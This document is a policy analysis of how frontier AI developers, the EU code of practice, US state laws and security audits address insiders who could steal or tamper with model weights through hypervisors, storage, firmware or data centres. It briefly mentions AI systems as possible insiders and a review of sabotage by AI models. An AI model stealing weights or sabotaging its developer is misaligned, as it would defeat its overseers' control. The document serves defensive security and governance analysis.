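Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, updates a version from a year earlier. It rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the same promise from the first version.

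The promise is very close to RAND's definition of SL3. Microsoft cites RAND's report as a source of best practice and uses the security levels as a "benchmark" for protecting unreleased weights and critical infrastructure, but doesn't commit to a particular level.

Microsoft says it secures the full stack because it operates the infrastructure on which it trains and runs its models. By that reasoning, its framework should address the people who maintain that infrastructure, but it covers Microsoft's own data centre staff only through the general phrase "insider threats". It promises safeguards at the "infrastructure, model, and system layers" but doesn't mention hypervisors, firmware, guards or technicians.

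Microsoft's safeguards for high-risk models also limit access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. A hypervisor administrator is not on any of these teams, but as with RAND's caps on access, it is unclear whether the limit covers someone who can copy the weights without formal permission.

Microsoft is more specific about critical-risk models, such as one that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. It says its safeguards for these models will "likely include" physical limits on bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world. This comes closest of any of these developers' plans to RAND's hardware limit at SL4, but it is only a forecast, and Microsoft says that security for such models needs more work and investment.

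Amazon, which sells the lower layers as a cloud operator, names them more often than other developers do. Microsoft and Google also sell these layers, but their policies mostly use general phrases.

### Hosting another company's model

Amazon's policy covers "frontier models developed by Amazon", and Microsoft's governs "first party frontier model development". Microsoft also tests another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Hosting a model doesn't by itself bring it under either policy.

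Amazon and Microsoft host other developers' most valuable models. Amazon's safety policy would not cover a technician who stole Claude's weights from an Amazon data centre. Whether Anthropic's 2025 standard covered that technician depends on the disputed meaning of "insider". OpenAI's rule on screening "employees and contractors" may also leave out Microsoft's technicians. A developer and its host could each reasonably think the other is responsible, unless their contract settles it.

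The developer may also have little control over the servers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using many companies' models, runs the models in an account that their developers can't enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developers, but it also means that a developer can't administer the machines that hold its weights and presumably depends on AWS for records of what happens there.

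For such a developer, AWS's product descriptions say more than Amazon's safety policy, which doesn't mention Mantle, a newer part of Bedrock. AWS says it has "intentionally excluded any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data" in Mantle. Another company's weights may not count as customer data, but AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* also advertises Mantle's "protection for model weights".

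### Descriptions and promises

Amazon's framework contains both commitments and product descriptions. Amazon makes a commitment when it says it "will implement" security measures for a dangerous model, because other people can tell if the company later breaks its word. Its statement that its AI servers use Nitro is a product description, which tells customers how the system works.

If Amazon moved its models to servers whose administrators could log in, the description would no longer be accurate, but Amazon wouldn't have broken a promise as long as it judged the new arrangement adequate. Amazon says its future measures "will build on" its current practices, which makes such a reversal unlikely but doesn't commit Amazon to keeping any one practice.

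AWS used Nitro as a selling point before Amazon had a safety policy. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024) reported that in April 2024 AWS told customers that Nitro was the cornerstone of its AI security and that the security of model weights was "paramount". Amazon's framework repeats much of this message, so a reader can easily mistake a sales argument for a safety commitment.

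AWS guarantees Nitro's limits on operator access in its service terms, so a developer that rents servers from AWS can enforce that guarantee, but the public has no such guarantee about Amazon's own models. Amazon could fix this with one sentence, for example by committing to keep any model above its thresholds on hosts without operator access.

### Meta, xAI and NVIDIA

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of its policy. Only a few sentences of its 44 pages contain security commitments for weights. For the frontier models it releases, Meta maintains a "baseline of controls" against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors". The framework doesn't describe the baseline, cite a RAND level, or mention any layer below the software.

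Meta promises "heightened access controls" and other security protections for high-risk models. For critical-risk models, which need the access controls most, it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it doesn't apply to high-risk models. Meta may partly make up for this by continuing to develop a critical-risk model only if the risk is within acceptable levels.

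Meta's first version, from February 2025, was more specific about who could have access. METR quotes it as limiting access to "a core research team" for high-risk models and to "a small number of experts" for critical-risk ones. Read literally, both limits excluded infrastructure staff. The second version drops these limits without listing the change in its change log, but it adds tampering and internal attackers. Meta also promises to outline its weight security in a "preparedness report" for each major release, which may supply some of the missing detail. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced one for its Muse Spark model on 8 April.

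xAI, the developer of Grok and part of SpaceX since February 2026, changed its list of attackers within six months. In December 2025, xAI (2025) said its security was sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The current version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It promises a documented "Security Goal" that names the attackers its measures are designed to stop, including insiders, sophisticated non-state groups and state-sponsored actors.

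This list is much longer, but xAI no longer says that its security is sufficient against anyone on it. xAI names the same three controls as before: encryption of weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfers. The monitoring might catch an administrator who sends weights over a network, if it runs somewhere the administrator can't control. xAI doesn't say where the monitoring runs, or whether the weights stay encrypted in a server's memory.

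xAI has also based its security on NIST's SP 800-171, a standard for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified US government information. The standard has sections on physical protection, equipment maintenance and personnel, so it covers some infrastructure staff indirectly. A reader of xAI's own text wouldn't learn this.

NVIDIA says the least about weights. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out a policy that applies from August 2025, when NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models. If a model showed frontier capabilities before release, NVIDIA would "initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and ensure "rigorous security protocols". The policy doesn't name an attacker or a control. It cites a RAND publication on evaluating AI, but not RAND's security levels. For AI products in general, NVIDIA lets engineering teams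 choose their own controls, because it considers a fixed list impractical for so many kinds of model.

NVIDIA's commitment on weights doesn't mention the confidential computing features of the GPUs it sells, which are some of the strongest protection available against infrastructure insiders. NVIDIA may use these features for its own models, but it hasn't promised to.

The policy also assesses only the risks of NVIDIA's own AI products. NVIDIA's firmware engineers write code that runs beneath many other developers' models, and the policy would not cover an engineer who misused that position.

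The first table compares the five policies, and the second grades them on each layer. None of the five says whether its rules on insiders apply to contractors.

| Company | Version | Attackers the security should stop | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Undated, from about February 2025 | Not specified | None |
| Microsoft | Second version, February 2026 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Levels used as a benchmark, none chosen |
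| Meta | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | Internal and external actors | None |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Insiders, sophisticated non-state groups, state-sponsored actors | None |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | Not specified | None |

| Company | Insiders as a threat | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Named | Named: Nitro | Named as part of Nitro | Named: encrypted checkpoints | Named: staff kept out of software, access records |
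| Microsoft | Named | Implied: infrastructure safeguards | Implied: infrastructure safeguards | Implied: encrypted weights | Implied: infrastructure safeguards |
| Meta | Named | Implied: "internal" attackers | Implied: "external" attackers | Implied: "internal" attackers | Implied: "internal" attackers |
| xAI | Named | Implied: insider threats | Implied: NIST standard | Implied: encrypted weights | Implied: NIST standard |
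| NVIDIA | Implied: "essential personnel" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

NVIDIA's "rigorous security protocols" could cover hypervisors or buildings, but the phrase is too broad to suggest that they do. Meta's commitment is only slightly stronger, in that it covers every insider who might steal or alter the weights.

These three policies go little further than access controls and logging, and Meta's and NVIDIA's commitments on weights don't mention logs. A policy's length is a poor guide to how much it covers infrastructure. Amazon's eight pages contain far more about it than Meta's 44, which are mostly about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

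### Four smaller developers, and China

METR found that twelve of the twenty companies that had agreed to publish frontier safety policies had done so by December 2025. All but Naver, a South Korean internet company, included security for model weights.

Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, bases its measures on RAND's report. It promises controls that would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. It also promises to compartmentalize internal access to training systems, code and weights. Magic will apply these measures only once it has evidence that its models have dangerous capabilities. METR's excerpts don't include a commitment by Magic to a RAND level.

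G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has its own scale of four security levels, whose numbers don't match RAND's. At G42's level 2, it should be "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights. That goal is more ambitious than RAND's SL2, which isn't designed to stop insiders or states. But the passages METR quotes describe G42's goals without naming the controls that would keep out a storage administrator.

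Cohere, a Canadian developer, names insider threats and lists more controls, including "just-in-time access", which gives people permission only when they need it, and software that monitors its cloud infrastructure for intruders. It restricts internal access to unreleased weights even more tightly. Like the equivalent rules at larger developers, these controls work best against people who have to ask for access. Cohere doesn't promise in the quoted policy text to hide the weights from an infrastructure provider, nor does it state that as a goal of its encrypted service.

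METR's list doesn't include a Chinese developer, although one of them, Zhipu, signed the 2024 Seoul commitments to publish such a policy.

### When the weights are public anyway

Some developers publish the weights of their models. Meta's policy allows "open releases", and NVIDIA describes itself as a provider of open-source models. Once anyone can download a model, an insider gains nothing by stealing that version, and the developer can no longer see from its query logs how people use it.

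Theft still matters before the release. A developer may still be deciding whether a model is safe to publish, and a theft would take that decision away. Developers also make versions they never intend to publish. Meta's testing, for example, may include training "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse requests. Anyone who stole one would have a model without the public version's safeguards.

Tampering may be the greater danger for an open model. If a storage administrator altered the weights after testing but before publication, everyone who downloaded the model would get the altered version. Users can compare a file's hash with the one the developer published, but this detects only changes made after the developer calculated the hash.

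The developer also couldn't undo the damage. Simkin and colleagues suggest responding to misuse by withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier version, but neither would affect copies people had already downloaded. They acknowledge that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once a model is available for download.

Of the five larger companies in this group, only Meta explicitly promises in its policy to protect weights against tampering. The promise suits a company that may publish its weights, but Meta doesn't say how it would detect a change. A useful safeguard would be to record a signed hash of the exact weights that passed its tests, store it where storage administrators can't alter it, and check the files against it just before release.

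## Do laws and outside audits reach these layers?

The EU's code of practice for advanced AI covers infrastructure staff more fully than any of the US state laws on frontier models. Developers that follow it register every stored copy of their unreleased weights, restrict entry to data centres, and screen contractors as well as employees. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to describe how it protects its weights, but let the developer choose the safeguards. Outside audits could check both sets of commitments, but the most common kind of security audit can leave out the cloud provider that runs the servers.

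### The EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

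A signatory starts by writing a Security Goal that lists the attackers its measures should stop, which must include insiders. The code's examples of insiders include senior managers and senior researchers, so an exclusion like the one Anthropic adopted in May 2025 would be hard to justify in a Security Goal.

The code defines insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and also counts accidental leaks. The definition depends on access and doesn't mention an employer, so it probably covers a cloud provider's hypervisor administrator, although most of the examples are a developer's own people. The code's definition of non-state external threats supports this reading, because it describes a group with resources much like RAND's OC3 but no existing access to the target. A provider's administrator already has access, so one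 who wasn't an insider would fit only the catch-all of "other expected threat actors".

The most specific measures concern storage. The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. A storage administrator who replicated a volume to another managed site might not trigger the alert, but an inspector could notice that the copy wasn't in the register. The developer also encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the server. This makes a stolen drive useless but offers less protection against a host administrator, who may be able to make the chip unlock the weights without extracting the key.

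The code allows developers to decrypt weights only into "non-persistent memory", which loses its contents when the power goes off. A developer that followed this rule strictly would have to disable hypervisor snapshots on the machines that run its models. Developers should also use confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested, hardware-based trusted execution environments. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing the risk, so the measure isn't purely optional, but the developer is the first to judge whether it's needed. The code leaves out RAND's condition that the hardware resist physical attacks.

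Under the code, only "required personnel" may enter the data centres, and the developer has the sites inspected regularly for unauthorised people and devices. A repair technician is required personnel, and the code doesn't call for an escort or a second person during repairs, though an inspection might find a device the technician left behind.

The rule on background checks is broader than most developers' own rules. It covers employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage access to them. That wording fits a hypervisor administrator well because it doesn't depend on formal permission. But as with OpenAI's screening rule, it is unclear whether a cloud provider's employee counts as the developer's contractor. The code also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without explaining the term, which might include,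 for example, offering staff a fake bribe.

A developer can replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. It can also skip the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

### One phrase in three state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

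New York's amended law uses the same phrase, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of SB 315 from before the governor signed it. The phrase covers copying and tampering, but not an administrator who runs the model without a log. The California law and the Illinois bill do separately address how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use.

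Neither the California law nor the Illinois bill defines "internal". This hardly matters for this clause, which covers both internal and external parties. A cloud provider's storage administrator is therefore covered either way, which avoids the dispute over Anthropic's use of "insider". But a developer could meet the duty with a few general sentences about access controls.

Whistleblower protection does depend on employment. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the signed Illinois law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A provider's technician who saw a colleague copy a drive probably wouldn't qualify.

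The table grades the texts by layer.

| Text | Insiders as a threat | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Named | Implied: confidential computing, memory rule | Implied: updates, attestation | Named: register of copies, encryption | Named: restricted entry, inspections |
| California, New York and Illinois | Named: "internal" parties | Implied: cybersecurity practices | Implied: cybersecurity practices | Implied: cybersecurity practices | Implied: cybersecurity practices |

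The state laws have more force than these grades suggest, because they make a developer's own published commitments binding. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. It must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about how it implements the framework. If the law covers Amazon, and Amazon moved its models off Nitro without disclosing the change, its safety policy's description of those servers could become a misleading statement, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

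This also gives developers a reason to make less specific commitments, because a promise of "robust security" is harder to break than a promise to put a hardware limit on outgoing data.

### When does a theft have to be reported?

In California and Illinois, unauthorised access, modification or theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a storage administrator copied an unreleased model and sold it, the developer wouldn't have to tell either state unless someone was hurt or the theft led to another listed harm.

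The EU code is much stricter and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. The code gives the theft of weights as an example. But the developer may not notice a theft if the only record of the copy is in a provider's storage log.

### What a clean SOC 2 report can leave out

Business customers often check a technology company's security by asking for its SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on whether the company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a year, which the auditor checks by testing samples of real activity.

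The criteria are general, and the company chooses its own controls to meet them. An auditor can therefore give a clean opinion to a developer with no limit on outgoing data and no confidential computing.

A company's audit report can cover a supplier's controls in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the report names the supplier's service and lists the controls the company assumes the supplier has. The auditor doesn't test those controls but still checks how the company monitors the supplier. Companies usually carve out large cloud providers, which have thousands of customers and couldn't easily admit an auditor for each.

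Suppose a developer rents all its servers and carves the cloud provider out of its audit. During the year, the developer's staff make 1,200 requests to access the weights. The auditor samples 40 and finds that a second person approved each one. The auditor also confirms that managers reviewed access lists every quarter and that nobody deleted the query logs, and so issues a clean opinion.

In June, a hypervisor administrator at the provider took a snapshot of a machine running the model. The snapshot created no access request, so it wasn't among the 1,200 requests from which the auditor drew the sample, and a larger sample would have missed it too. The report is accurate about everything the auditor tested, and a careful reader can see from the carve-out that the hypervisor wasn't tested.

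The developer can fill some of this gap with the provider's SOC 2 report. The developer needs to check that the report covers June and includes the service and region it uses. If the provider's audit period ended in September, the developer may have only an unaudited letter from the provider's management for the rest of the year. The report may also exclude the company that owns the building. It will list controls the provider expects from customers, such as managing their own encryption keys, and the developer's auditor has to test those controls.

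| Safeguard in the example | Developer's audit | Provider's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval to access the weights | Tested | Not covered |
| Control of the developer's encryption keys | Tested, if the developer lists it as a control | Assumed of customers |
| Limits on hypervisor administrators | Assumed | Tested, if the service is in scope |
| Guards and visitor records | Assumed | Tested, or assumed of the building's operator |
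| Honesty of the GPU maker's firmware engineers | Not covered | Usually not covered |

If the two reports fit together, they give reasonable evidence about the people in the middle rows. They still don't show that the combined controls would stop a determined insider, because neither auditor tried to answer that question.

### ISO 27001 and FedRAMP High

ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a working system for managing its security risks. The 2022 version lists 93 possible controls, including 14 physical controls, 8 on personnel, and others on suppliers and cloud services. The company decides which apply and justifies leaving out the rest. A certificate therefore shows that the company considered technicians and suppliers, but it is weak evidence of how strictly the company controls them. It may cover only one office or product, so a reader has to check whether it includes the systems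 that hold weights.

FedRAMP High is more prescriptive, and of the three schemes it covers the lower layers best. The US government uses it to approve cloud services for its most sensitive unclassified data. Its baseline contains about 400 controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and a provider can't simply choose its own list. The controls include screening staff, supervising maintenance workers who lack the necessary authorisation, inspecting their tools, and checking the integrity of firmware. An independent assessor tests the controls, and monitoring continues after approval.

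FedRAMP approval covers only the servers inside the approved service's boundary. If a developer sells its model to federal agencies through an approved cloud region, the same weights may also be on a training cluster or in a commercial region outside that boundary, and an insider needs to steal only one copy. FedRAMP's first priority is also protecting government data, so its controls don't specifically limit how fast a terabyte of weights can leave.

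### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028. New York's law originally had a similar requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York later amended its law, and by July 2026 Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither New York's law nor California's required independent audits.

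The auditor has to assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, which include following its own framework, so what the auditor examines depends on what the developer wrote. A developer whose framework doesn't mention firmware can pass without anyone examining its firmware. If the developer has promised that two people will approve every copy of the weights, the auditor can ask whether this includes copies made by storage replication.

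The bill also calls for a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how its employees and contractors carry them out. This may be an auditor's best basis for examining infrastructure staff. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. But the bill doesn't expressly give the auditor access to running systems or to a cloud provider's records. A developer that rents its servers may be able to offer only its provider's SOC 2 report.

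Illinois legislators argued about who should be allowed to audit AI developers. In May 2026 the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, as WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported. Amendments then set out auditor qualifications. Under the signed law, Morrison Foerster notes, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An audit team could meet the competence requirement without including anyone who knows data centres well enough to examine a hypervisor.

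The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework is liable, so it could be fined for a false promise about infrastructure. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a published finding of a violation may matter more than the fine.

### The White House Accord

Federal audits may start sooner, though no company is required to have one. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

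*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published in December. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

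The commitments refer to "model safety" and "technical safety controls" but don't mention weights, insiders or data centres. A company could reasonably include weight security among these controls, or decide that they concern only how its models behave. It has some time to choose, because it hires the auditor a month before its minimum standards are due.

Amazon and Microsoft host other developers' models but are not among the accord's six signatories, so an auditor for Anthropic or OpenAI would need help from companies that promised nothing under it. This is less of a problem for Google, whose signature covers both the model and most of the infrastructure.

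People who sell audits have criticised the accord too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" when discussing who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argued that a credible market also keeps careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms could gain from stricter rules, but the point about undercutting seems right. An auditor who insisted on testing a cloud provider's hypervisor would take longer and charge more than one who accepted a carve-out.

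Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. A binding accord could affect Illinois, which will let developers comply through a federal regime if that regime includes independent audits and the state finds it substantially equivalent. The present accord seems too loose to qualify.

### Ratings of developers' security

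Several organisations already assess AI developers, mostly without entering their buildings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on published material and their answers to a questionnaire. No company scored above C+ in the December 2025 edition. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers' published policies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest in its 2025 ratings, with 35 percent.

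These scores are useful for comparing what companies promise. They can't show whether a storage administrator acting alone can copy a model, and a developer could improve its score by publishing more without changing its systems.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage examined the company's reasoning in more depth. But that report was about sabotage by AI models, and METR assessed a written argument. Under its current policy, Anthropic will have outsiders review some of its Risk Reports with little or no redaction. These reviewers could question Anthropic's claims about weight security, but they would not necessarily test them.

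| Assessment | What the assessors used | Did they inspect systems? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (2025) | Published material and questionnaires | No |
| SaferAI's ratings (2025) | Published policies | No |
| METR's review for Anthropic (2025) | A report and the company's answers | No |
| NCC Group's review of AWS's Nitro | The design | Not every running server |
| Security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic (reported in December 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

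The last row refers to the reviews that the Financial Times reported. Their value as evidence about infrastructure staff depends on whether the reviewers tried to copy weights through a hypervisor or storage system, or only interviewed people and read policies.

### Who should know the details?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about their security. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of people with emergency access to choose whom to bribe, and a thief who knew the exact threshold of a traffic alarm could copy slowly enough to stay below it. The state laws let developers redact documents to protect their cybersecurity, though California's requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

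Withholding security details from the public mainly hinders outsiders, including any who might recruit an insider. It works less well against infrastructure insiders, because a hypervisor administrator already knows which actions create a log entry and a technician knows where the cameras are. Secrecy also hides weak controls from people who could complain about them.

A developer can instead show the details to an auditor who keeps them confidential. The Illinois bill lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site, without copying it or taking notes away. SOC 2 reports already circulate mostly under confidentiality agreements. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives each developer's unredacted report on a model's security, unless national security law requires redactions. The report must explain how the developer's measures meet its Security Goal and how far they align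 with guidance such as RAND's. The public gets a summary if one is necessary to manage the risk.

One objection is that every auditor is another person who could leak. A firm that audited several developers would know all their weaknesses. Reading on site reduces that risk but slows the work. A second objection is that confidential reading may not lead to any checking. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls, but not data centre visits, as examples of the enforcement actions open to the Commission since August 2026. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The code asks for outside security reviews only "as appropriate", where a developer's own expertise is inadequate.

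The public also has to trust an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. An auditor could publish facts that would help readers judge the conclusion but be of little use to a thief, such as which layers the team tested, whether the audit excluded the cloud provider, and whether anyone tried to copy the weights with an administrator's privileges.
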